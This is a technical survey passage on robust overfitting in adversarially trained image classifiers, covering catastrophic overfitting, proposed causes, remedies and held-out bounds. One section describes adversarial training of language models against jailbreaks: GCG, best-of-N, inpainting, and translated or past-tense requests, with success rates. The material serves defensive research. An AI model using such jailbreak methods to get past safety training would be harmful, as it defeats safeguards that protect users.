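A weak attack is most misleading when it is used in training. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and a network can learn to defeat that step without becoming robust. Its loss surface becomes so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to a harmful perturbation, though a few smaller steps still find one. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under the single-step attack can be very high while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero.

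Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the inner maximisation that makes the network fail on training and test images alike, so the gap under PGD can be close to zero. Rice and colleagues explain how to distinguish it from robust overfitting. Running a stronger attack on a single batch of training images is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting doesn't show on the training images, because the error there keeps falling under the same attack.

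The two can also occur separately. When Rice's group trained with single steps of 10/255, the network eventually overfitted catastrophically. Steps of 7/255 prevented this, but the test error under PGD still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training. Single-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast methods, cites remedies for catastrophic overfitting published as recently as 2025.

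### The first measurements on image classifiers

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks. It fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. On clean test images, its accuracy was about 87%. (The paper calls this figure an error, but a network can't do worse on clean images than on attacked ones.) The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 13 points on clean images and about 53 points under attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was around 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images.

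Two years later, Rice and colleagues tracked test error throughout training. The table gives their test errors in per cent for PGD adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack, at the checkpoint with the lowest error under attack and at the end of training (averaged over the last five epochs).

| Dataset | Radius | Under attack, lowest | Under attack, end | Clean, same checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
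| House numbers | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, the clean error improved slightly while the error under attack became much worse. Anyone who monitored only clean images would have continued training. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack dipped shortly after the learning rate first fell at epoch 100, then rose. On the house-number dataset, it started to rise before any change in the learning rate.

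Robust overfitting is the difference between the last and the lowest test error. Rice and colleagues also plot the error on attacked training images, and the gap at any epoch is the difference between the test error and this training error. On CIFAR-10, the test error rose by 8.2 points after its lowest point while the training error continued to fall, so the gap, which was already substantial, grew by more than 8.2 points.

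In a similar run, *Better Diffusion Models* trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was almost zero. The final gap was at most 53.5 points, because accuracy on test images was 46.5% under 40 steps of PGD and training accuracy can't exceed 100%. The paper's figure of nearly 60 points is therefore too high. The upper bound of 53.5 points is still about six times the robust overfitting in the same run, which was 9.2 points.

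The 22.8-point rise in ImageNet error is exaggerated because it is measured from the lowest point on a noisy curve, which is partly luck. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, and the standard deviation of its error over the last five epochs was 8.9 points. The released network's initial error of 66.4% is a safer baseline because they did not select it from the curve. From that baseline, the error rose by 19.1 points, still much more than the noise in a five-epoch average.

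Rice's results suggest that part of the shortfall Schmidt and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 came from training for too long. Schmidt and colleagues reached 47% accuracy, wrote that no known approach exceeded 50%, and suspected that the dataset was too small. Rice's run, on a similar network, ended at 48.6%, but its best checkpoint reached 56.8%.

### How the gap changes with the size of the training set

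In the experiments by Hayes mentioned earlier, adversarial training had a larger gap than ordinary training only on large training sets. Hayes trained ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ordinary training or adversarial training with a radius of 8/255. The adversarial runs used either the fast gradient sign method or ten steps of PGD. For the smaller sets, Hayes repeated each experiment five times with different random subsets and averaged the results. This approximates an average over training samples, unlike repeated runs on the same images.

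One run of ordinary training on only 100 images shows how large the gap can be on small training sets. Training losses were concentrated near zero, while test losses averaged 3.7 and ranged from 0 to 19.1. A loss of 19.1 means the network gave the right label a probability of about one in 200 million. Confident mistakes like this can dominate the cross-entropy gap, so the gap in error rates might look different.

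All these gaps are in clean loss. Repeating the experiment with the adversarial loss would tell us more about the AT gap, and the set-up allows it.

### Where the gap stands now

Public leaderboards don't show the gap between training and test accuracy, because they list only test accuracy. Bunzel counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category of *RobustBench*, with an average accuracy of 53.4% under AutoAttack. The best model reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Its gap under attack can be at most 24.7 points, even if it classifies every training image correctly. The gap for Schmidt's network was about twice as large.

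Two recent papers do report training figures, which the next table compares with the 2018 result. All rows are for CIFAR-10 under PGD, with accuracies in per cent. In the last four rows, the training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap. The last two rows come from a comparison of eight methods on the same wide residual network.

| Source and method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
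|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, PGD training | about 100 | 47 | about 50 |
| *PRBench*, PGD training | 74.5 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| *PRBench*, TRADES | 69.3 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| *Adaptive Causal Alignment*, method with the largest gap | 68.2 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| *Adaptive Causal Alignment*, its own method | 64.7 | 61.9 | 2.9 |

The gap falls by about 50 points from the first row to the last. Test accuracy under attack rises by 15 points, and the remaining 35 come from lower training accuracy. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the newer networks fit the training set less closely.

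The gap also depends heavily on the set-up. For the method proposed in *Adaptive Causal Alignment*, it falls to 0.7 points with a ResNet-18 trained partly on generated images, while one method in *PRBench* has a gap of 27.4 points with a ResNet-18. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, has a gap of 17.4 points with a ResNet-18 in *PRBench*, but in *Adaptive Causal Alignment* its gap is 9.5 points with a much larger network and 4.6 with a ResNet-50. Training length is one likely reason. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* trains for 100 epochs and first lowers the learning rate at epoch 80, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues noticed that a short schedule of this kind works like early stopping.

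A small difference between two methods' gaps is weak evidence that the methods differ. In the comparison of eight methods on CIFAR-10, the two smallest gaps, 2.86 and 3.51 points, differ by 0.65 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.5. Some of that error cancels in the difference because both networks are tested on the same images, but we can't tell how much from a single reported figure for each method.

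Gaps tend to be larger on harder datasets. For the same eight methods and the same network, *Adaptive Causal Alignment* reports gaps of 3.1 to 15.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 to 19.7 on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so a large training set doesn't guarantee a small gap.

The most robust networks train mostly on generated images, so it is unclear which images count as the training set. The best network in *Better Diffusion Models* trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, with a fifth drawn from the original training images and the rest from a pool of 50 million generated ones. It therefore saw each original about 400 times and each generated image fewer than twice on average. We should measure the gap on the originals separately, because an average over both kinds would mostly reflect the generated images, which the network has had little chance to memorise.

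Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 300 million generated images. In their scaling study, with few exceptions, the network saw each image only once. The running loss therefore has almost no selection bias, because it is computed on images the network has not yet trained on. But it estimates the loss on generated images, and the loss on real photographs may be higher or lower. An attack on the original training images would still be informative, because if the generator has memorised some of them, the network may do better on those than on test images without having seen them directly.

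Their best network reaches 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They showed people some of the attacked images that fooled it, and estimated that people would no longer give the original label to about 10% of attacked test images. If the same is true of the training set, a network could reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images only by memorising wrong labels. Such a network would probably have a gap of around 10 points between training and test accuracy, even if it classified every other attacked test image correctly.

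Generated data have also narrowed the gap in certified training, where accuracy counts only images proven robust, so a weak attack can't distort it. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that adding one million generated images mostly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, and that using five or ten million changed it little. Certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was still only 41.8%.

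## Finding what widens the gap in deep networks, and narrowing it

Researchers have proposed several causes for the large gaps in adversarially trained networks, including hard training examples, perturbations that get harder to learn from, easy memorisation, and the loss of features that several classes share. Each has some evidence, but most of it is correlational. The remedies are easier to judge, because we can check whether they lower the test error or only raise the training error. Early stopping narrows the gap mostly by raising the training error, while extra training data can lower the test error well below what early stopping achieves.

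### Fitting the hardest examples

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the gap to the training images that are hardest to fit. They average each image's adversarial loss over all epochs. An image's score is the share of training images with a higher average loss, with ties counted as half, so the hardest images score near 0 and the easiest near 1.

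One experiment trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the easiest, the hardest or a random selection from each class. Under PGD adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, random images produced the usual late rise in test error, while the easiest images produced no such rise. The hardest images led to more severe overfitting and did not produce a robust classifier. In ordinary training, the choice of images mattered much less, and even the hardest images gave a usable classifier.

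During training on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell fastest at first. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, while the test error under attack rose.

The experiment with subsets changes the data distribution as well as the difficulty, however, because the easiest and hardest images are not random draws from D. The difference between the error on these images and the error on the full test set therefore reflects both overfitting and the change of distribution. Some of the hardest images are also ambiguous or have the wrong label. A network that fits a wrong label under attack gives the wrong answer throughout the region around that image.

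The theory for linear classifiers assumes several groups of Gaussian data, where r_k is the distance of group k's class means from zero. A small r_k makes a group hard. If the training examples all come from a group with distance r, the adversarial test error is the average over all groups of

P(Z > r_k·g(r) − ε)

where Z is a standard normal variable and g increases with r. The training error is zero, so this is also the gap. Training on a harder group therefore gives a larger gap.

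Liu and colleagues also state that the disadvantage of training on hard examples always grows with the radius, but their formula does not support this. Take a single test group for which r_k·g(r) is 1 after training on hard examples and 2 after training on easy ones:

| Radius ε | Error after hard examples | Error after easy examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 points |
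| 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 points |
| 4 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.1 points |

The difference grows at first, then disappears as both errors approach 100%. In this model, adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training, so the adversary only matters at test time. The theory therefore can't explain how adversarial training changes what a network learns from hard examples.

For nonlinear models, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, a result they made the centre of their presentation at the machine learning conference ICML. For a model to reach a low adversarial training loss, its output must change steeply with its input, and the minimum steepness rises with the label noise and the radius. But this minimum is tiny for real networks. For 10,000 images and a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, it is at most about 0.03,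 even with the formula's distribution constant and logarithm set to 1. They calculated upper limits on the steepness of trained networks of about 145,000 with the easiest images, 936,000 with random ones and 5.7 million with the hardest. That order agrees with their explanation, but the theorem is much too weak to account for it.

The remedy is to put less emphasis on hard examples, by giving them weaker perturbations, easier targets or smaller weights. Liu and colleagues tried easier targets and smaller weights on a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.5% to 46.2% with smaller weights, and to 51.2% with easier targets, which mix the true label with a running average of the network's own predictions. The much larger gain from easier targets suggests that reducing the influence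 of hard examples is only part of the benefit.

Another group's method instead gives hard examples more weight. Liu and colleagues take its later failure against a stronger attack as support for their view. But Tian and Mao point to work by Yu, Han and colleagues, who blame examples with a low adversarial loss and remove some of them during training. The two views may be compatible, because an image can have a high average loss over training but a low loss once the network has memorised it.

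### Perturbations that become harder to learn from

Tian and Mao's retraining experiment, described earlier, showed that images perturbed against later checkpoints are harder to generalise from. They found the same on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the retrained network's test error rose from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. They attribute this to "local dispersion", which measures how much the result of PGD depends on where it starts.

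To calculate it for an image x, we start PGD from two random points, x + ρ and x + ρ′, within the allowed region around x. If Q(x + ρ) and Q(x + ρ′) are the perturbed images that PGD returns, then

local dispersion = E‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖₂²

Against a linear classifier, PGD with enough steps pushes each pixel to the same limit, either +ε or −ε, whatever the starting point, so the dispersion is zero. The dispersion is largest if every pixel is equally likely to end at +ε or −ε, independently for the two starting points. That maximum is 2ε²d, or about 6.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255.

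Tian and Mao estimated the dispersion from 250 pairs of starting points per image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it rose during adversarial training, along with the retrained network's test error. The perturbations also shrank while their directions spread out. They conjecture that the boundary between classes becomes more irregular as the network memorises its training data, so attacks from nearby points lead in different directions.

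They also prove a bound on the gap for the perturbed data. The part that involves dispersion is

(2β/√n) · (√(expected local dispersion) + ε√d)

where β is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the input. This bound is weak evidence for their explanation. It holds for a loss function chosen before drawing the sample, whereas the retrained network depends on the sample. For a function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a bound without any dispersion term. Moreover, the square root of the dispersion cannot exceed √2·ε√d. Even a rise from zero to the maximum would multiply this part of the bound by only 2.4 if β stayed the same, while the retrained network's error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. Dispersion may be a useful sign that a network has become irregular, but the theorem does not show that it causes the gap.

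This explanation suggests keeping the boundary smooth, for instance by penalising large weights more heavily, which narrowed the gap in Tian and Mao's experiments. But such a penalty helps much less than stopping early, as the comparison of remedies below shows.

### Memorising the training images one by one

*Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) examines why adversarially trained networks do well on clean test images but badly on attacked ones. Li and Li start with a network that classifies clean images well but has no protection against attacks. They then change its output to the correct label everywhere within the attack radius of each training image. The modified network withstands every attack on the training images and still classifies new clean images well, but new images remain as vulnerable to attack as before.

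They compare how many parameters a network needs for each kind of behaviour, with n training examples and d input values:

| Behaviour | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Accurate on clean data | polynomial in d (an assumption) |
| The same, and robust on the training examples | polynomial in d, plus about n·d up to logarithmic factors |
| Robust on new data | exponential in d for some distributions |

The conference version, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2025), keeps this comparison. It suggests that training leads to memorisation because true robustness would require too large a network.

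The counts do not match real networks well. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 154 million, about 14 times the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. Yet networks the size of a ResNet-18 can fit most of the training set under attack, so they must be storing far less than the construction requires. The exponential requirement applies to a specially designed distribution, and photographs may be much easier.

Li and Li's second result is about training itself. One patch of each input contains a signal of length α, pointing one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. The remaining patches contain random noise. During training, the adversary may perturb only the signal patch along the signal's own direction, and its radius is just below α. A two-layer network then goes through three stages:

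1. It learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs.
2. Progress on the signal almost stops, because the attack removes nearly all of it.
3. The network lowers its training loss by memorising the noise in each training example.

At the end of training, the training error under attack and the clean test error are both close to zero, but the test error under attack is close to 50% or higher.

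The noise is at right angles to the signal, so a classifier that uses only the signal's direction withstands every allowed attack, and a single neuron could represent it. Training misses this simple solution because fitting the noise lowers the loss faster once the attack has nearly cancelled the signal. The dynamics therefore point to the training algorithm as the cause, rather than to the complexity of robust classification or the size of the network.

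In a simulation with 20 training examples, accuracy under attack was 100% in training and 17.5% on test data, while clean test accuracy was 98.5%. But the attack radius equalled the length of the signal, so the adversary could erase the signal. No classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy under attack on new data, so any network that fitted the training set would have had a gap of at least 50 points, out of the 82.5 observed.

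Li and Li also trained networks of different sizes on real images. When they made a wide residual network ten times wider, its training accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.2% to 99.6%. On handwritten digits, their smaller networks gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. Fitting data under attack therefore takes more capacity, but these results don't show that large networks memorise a separate region around each image.

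If the problem is that robustness requires more capacity, larger networks should help. Rice and colleagues found that widening an already large network lowered the test error under attack, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, but robust overfitting occurred at every width they tested. More data should also help, because the capacity needed to memorise the training set grows in proportion to the number of examples, n.

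### Losing features that classes share

According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, networks overfit when they stop using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". While the loss is high, a network benefits from using wheels. Later, it can lower the training loss further by relying on features that only cars have.

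The study measures how much classes share features in the last layer of the network. For each class, it multiplies every feature by its weight in that class's score and averages the results over attacked test images. It then calculates the cosine similarity between classes, which is 1 if two classes use the features in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. The overall score is the sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

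For a PreActResNet-18, the score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, which corresponds to a drop in average similarity from about 0.28 to 0.10. Accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. The study found similar declines in sharing on other datasets, under ℓ2 attacks and in a vision transformer.

However, the score doesn't track robustness throughout training. At epoch 10, the score was 16.7 and accuracy under attack was 36.9%. The final network shared much less than the epoch 10 network but was more robust, so robustness can't depend on sharing alone.

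The study supports its explanation with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two classes. Every feature that a class has is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every other feature is zero. A linear classifier puts weight w₁ on a class's own feature and w₂ on its shared ones, and the adversary can move each feature by up to ε. The right class then beats a given rival by at least

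w₁·(own feature − 2ε) + w₂·(feature shared with the other rival − 2ε)

The training loss depends on the closer rival, and so on the smaller of two shared features, which averages μ − σ/√π. Adversarial training therefore gives the shared features a positive weight only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2, whereas it uses the class's own feature for any ε up to μ/2.

The study then proves that raising w₂ to equal w₁ makes the right class more likely to beat a given rival, and concludes that dropping shared features harms robustness. But a correct classification requires beating both rivals. With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.3, training sets w₂ to zero, and the classifier is right under attack 66% of the time. Making w₂ equal to w₁ raises the chance of beating one given rival to 71% but lowers the chance of beating both to 57%. Training drops the shared features at the same radius at which adding a small amount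 of w₂ starts to reduce accuracy. The model is therefore not evidence that training discards features that are still useful.

The remedy here is soft labels, which assign some probability to classes other than the right one. In knowledge distillation, another trained network supplies these probabilities. With distillation, the study found little difference in sharing between the best and last checkpoints. It also cites *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), whose method raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. That method also averages the network's weights over training, so soft labels may not account for the whole gain.

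### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The explanations may all be partly right. Hard images could force the network to draw an irregular boundary, for instance, and memorising them could crowd out shared features. To find out which of these causes the gap, we have to change one thing at a time:

- **Replace the hard images** with new ones of average difficulty, keeping the number of images the same. If hard images are the cause, the gap should shrink a great deal, even when measured on test images selected in the same way. If the cause is cheap memorisation, most of the gap should remain.
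- **Repeat Tian and Mao's retraining** on easy images only. If the retrained network's test error still rises at later checkpoints, the perturbations become harder to learn from even on images that were easy to fit.
- **Attack beyond the training radius.** A network that has memorised a region of radius ε around each training image should lose most of its advantage on those images once the radius goes slightly above ε.
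- **Keep the sharing score high** with an extra term in the training loss and ordinary labels. If the test error still rises late in training, the loss of shared features is a side effect.

Liu and colleagues' subsets come closest to the first of these experiments, but their training and test images differed in difficulty. The cross-class study offers a partial test by varying the radius. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy under attack fell by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255, whereas Liu and colleagues expect overfitting to get worse as the radius grows. The cross-class study interprets the smaller falls as a sign that networks trained at larger radii learn fewer shared features to begin with, and so have fewer to lose. But such networks may also fit fewer of the hard images, which would be consistent with Liu and colleagues' account. Comparing the training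 losses on easy and hard images at each radius would help to decide between these explanations.

### What the remedies do to training and test error

A remedy can narrow the gap by lowering the test error or by raising the training error, and only the first makes the network more robust. Early stopping does both. According to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18's accuracy under attack was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Around epoch 100, its training accuracy was only about 60%. Rice and colleagues used a validation set to choose when to stop training a network of the same type, and its test accuracy was 53.1%.

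By these figures, early stopping narrows the gap from 41 points to about 7. Of the 34-point reduction, about 24 points come from lower training accuracy and 10 from higher test accuracy.

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with other remedies on the same type of network. They tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, cutout, which masks part of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also tried semi-supervised training, adding 500,000 unlabelled images and labelling them with an ordinary classifier. The table gives test errors in per cent under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

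| Remedy | End of training | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1 | 40.2 |

(For early stopping, the first figure is for the checkpoint that the validation set selected.)

All of these improve on the error of about 57% that the weight perturbation paper reports at the end of plain adversarial training. But the penalties, cutout and mixup do not clearly beat early stopping. Their lowest errors are at most 0.4 points below early stopping's 46.7%, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for 10,000 test images. Rice and colleagues found that these methods were either too weak to prevent robust overfitting or so strong that the network fitted the training data poorly.

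Semi-supervised data gave a lowest error 6.5 points below that of early stopping. However, the error fluctuated widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five, so this method still needs a validation set to pick a good checkpoint.

Early stopping also explains some of the apparent progress from new training methods. TRADES had a published error of 43.4%, which researchers took as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained a plain PGD network with the same architecture, selected its best checkpoint on the test set, and measured 42.3% under the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. A fair comparison therefore has to choose each method's stopping point in the same way.

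**Weight perturbation.** This method makes the network robust to small changes in its own weights as well as in its inputs. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Perturb the images with PGD.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on the batch, limiting the shift in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights.
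4. Undo the shift and use this gradient to update the original weights.

Training thus aims to minimise the highest adversarial loss at any nearby setting of the weights. That loss is never below the loss at the current setting, so the method gives up some fit to the training data by design. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that the method consistently improves test accuracy under attack when combined with several training methods.

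The idea came from measurements of how quickly the adversarial loss rises as the weights move in a random direction. During plain adversarial training, the loss rose more steeply as the gap grew, which fits the increase in curvature that Xu and Zhang later observed. Earlier attempts to link steepness to the gap had failed because they reused perturbations computed for the original weights, and so underestimated the loss at the shifted weights. Among the methods compared, early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap but not the highest test accuracy, because its training accuracy was low. Neither a flat loss nor a small gap is therefore enough to identify the best network, and comparisons of remedies should report training and test error separately.

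Chen and colleagues used learned smoothing, which combines knowledge distillation with weight averaging, and report better accuracy on both clean and attacked test images across five datasets. They also tested their networks with transfer attacks, to rule out that smoothing had merely made gradients less useful to the attacker.

Softer labels can improve accuracy without lowering the test loss. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) softens labels in a similar way. In its experiments, the cross-entropy on attacked test images, measured with the original labels, was higher on average than after plain adversarial training.

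A ten-class example shows how this can happen. One network always gives the right label a probability of 0.25 and every other label 0.083. It classifies every image correctly, but its cross-entropy is 1.39. A second network gives the right label 0.9 on half of the images and 0.2 on the other half, where it gives a wrong label a higher probability. Its error rate is 50%, but its cross-entropy is 0.86.

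**Extra and generated data.** The best recent results come from training on far more images. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% test accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024 with up to 300 million generated images, and the best model in Bunzel's 2026 count reaches 75.3%. These are real improvements, because higher test accuracy cannot come from a worse fit to the training set. Bartoldson's group also used larger networks and much more computation, so the improvements are not due to data alone.

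The training method also affects how much a network gains from extra data. Liu and colleagues took a wide residual network with 52.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and trained it for five more epochs with extra images. Plain adversarial training raised its accuracy to 55.5%. Giving hard examples less weight and penalising differences between predictions on clean and attacked images raised it to 57.0% instead.

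### Adversarial training of language models

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests. An attacker searches for prompts that make the model comply, and developers train the model to refuse them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this work has concentrated on finding strong attacks around a fixed set of prompts and neglected how well those prompts represent the ones users might write. A model may resist an optimised attack and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

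Researchers minimise the empirical robust risk (the adversarial training loss) but care about the population robust risk (the adversarial test loss). When the training prompts are random draws from the population, the difference between the two is the overfitting gap.

Their method, distributional adversarial training, generates more varied prompts before attacking them. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Given the start of a harmful response, the diffusion model can therefore suggest prompts that might have led to it. The procedure has three steps:

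1. For each harmful behaviour in a training set, generate 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful response.
2. Run them on the model to be trained and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers. This gives 1,600 prompts in total.
3. Train on these prompts while perturbing the numerical vectors that represent their words. The loss rewards refusals and penalises the harmful response, and another term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

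The perturbations have no fixed radius. Only the number of attack steps limits them, so the training loss depends on how the attack runs as well as on the data.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. GCG optimises a string of characters against the model, best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses a diffusion model to write prompts. The last column gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded, including two attacks not shown in the table.

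| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Perturbed word vectors, original prompts | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT, a mixture of attack types | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Generated prompts and perturbation | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Perturbation protects against optimised and random attacks, and generated prompts protect against inpainting, but the model needs both to resist all five attacks reasonably well. On Qwen2.5-14B, the full method lowered the success rate of the combined attacks to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. With 100 requests, the standard errors are about four or five points, so this difference is much too large to be sampling noise.

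More varied training prompts also helped. As the number of generated prompts per behaviour increased from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting attacks fell from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality mattered too. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with only 39% for the 16 least effective.

The main weakness is that the full method is much better than its rivals only against inpainting, which generates prompts in the same way as the training procedure. Against GCG on Llama, it did slightly worse than training on the original prompts. The main comparison doesn't include translated or past-tense requests, although these motivated the work, so it is unclear how well the method covers the prompts that people would actually write.

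The models also became less helpful. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as after training on the original prompts. Qwen's fell from 0.75 to 0.46, whereas it scored 0.54 after training on the original prompts.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the loss is between −M and M, and the generated prompts differ from the real ones by at most τ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then the two populations' adversarial losses differ by at most 2Mτ. The theorem compares average losses over whole distributions, but the model trains on only 1,600 prompts and can still overfit them. Keeping only the most effective prompts also moves the training distribution away from the one the diffusion model generates. The theorem therefore does not bound the overfitting gap, and τ is also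 unknown.

To measure the gap, we would attack the finished model on its 1,600 training prompts and on new prompts, generated and filtered in the same way, for harmful behaviours it did not train on. The table gives success rates only on test requests, so it shows that the method improved robustness to the attacks tested, but not how much of the improvement came from a smaller gap. Translated and past-tense requests would need a separate test, because any extra loss on them could come from a change of distribution as well as from overfitting.

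## Correcting the training loss or replacing it with an upper bound

Four main methods replace an adversarial training loss with a figure that is not biased downwards. We can test the model on held-out data, add an estimate of the gap to the training loss, count the training examples that shape the model, or take the worst case over distributions close to the sample. For deep networks, only held-out data give a guarantee tight enough to use. The other three methods need no extra data, but they depend on a smooth loss, a convex training problem or a sample large compared with the space of possible inputs.

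### Testing on held-out data

Suppose we set aside m examples before training and use them once, to test the finished model. As for any model fixed in advance, their average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the test loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ held-out loss + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012. This margin doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on whether training reached a minimum. For an error rate of 30%, the usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin of 0.0075, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance.

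Choosing between models on the held-out set weakens the guarantee slightly. For 100 checkpoints from a run that never used the held-out data, dividing δ by 100 makes the bound hold for all of them at once, including the one with the lowest held-out loss. This raises the margin only to 0.0195.

Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. The loss can be capped at 10, but this multiplies the margin by ten, to 0.12, and the bound then holds only for the capped loss.

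The bound also applies only to the loss that the chosen attack finds. To bound the true adversarial error, we can apply it to the fraction of held-out examples that have not been proven robust.

Holding out 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves only 40,000 for training. If we later retrain on all 50,000, the bound still applies only to the network trained on 40,000.

### A formula for the gap in large samples

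We can estimate the gap from the training sample when the loss is smooth and the model has few parameters compared with n. As before, θ* has the lowest test loss and θ̂ minimises the training loss. Let H be the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the test loss at θ*, and let V be the covariance matrix of a single example's loss gradient at θ*.

1. The gradient of the training loss at θ*, written s, is an average of n independent gradients. Its mean is zero, because θ* minimises the test loss, and its covariance is V/n.
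2. Near θ*, the training loss is roughly quadratic with curvature H, so its minimum is at θ̂ ≈ θ* − H⁻¹s.
3. Moving from θ* to θ̂ lowers the training loss by about sᵀH⁻¹s/2 and raises the test loss by about the same amount.
4. The expectation of sᵀH⁻¹s is tr(H⁻¹V)/n, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

At θ* itself the training loss is unbiased, so

gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹V)/n

In large samples, then, half of the gap is the amount by which the training loss falls below the best achievable test loss, and the other half is the fitted model's excess risk. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) derive the excess-risk half for problems that maximise a reward in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*.

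In least squares, an example's gradient is −2ex, where e is the noise and x the features. If Σ is the average of xxᵀ, then V = 4σ²Σ and H = 2Σ. H⁻¹V is therefore 2σ² times the identity matrix, and the formula gives the classical result, 2σ²p/n. This value is much too low for new inputs when p is close to n.

If the loss is minus the log-probability of the data and the model is correct, H equals V and the gap is p/n. This is the correction in the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. For a logistic regression with 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the gap is 0.01.

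The formula also gives the bias of cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Each model is trained on less data than the final one, so the estimated test loss is too high on average. Iyengar and colleagues calculate this bias, and for ERM it is 1/(2(K − 1)) of the gap, or an eighth with five parts. Leaving out one example at a time nearly eliminates the bias but requires n training runs.

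### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

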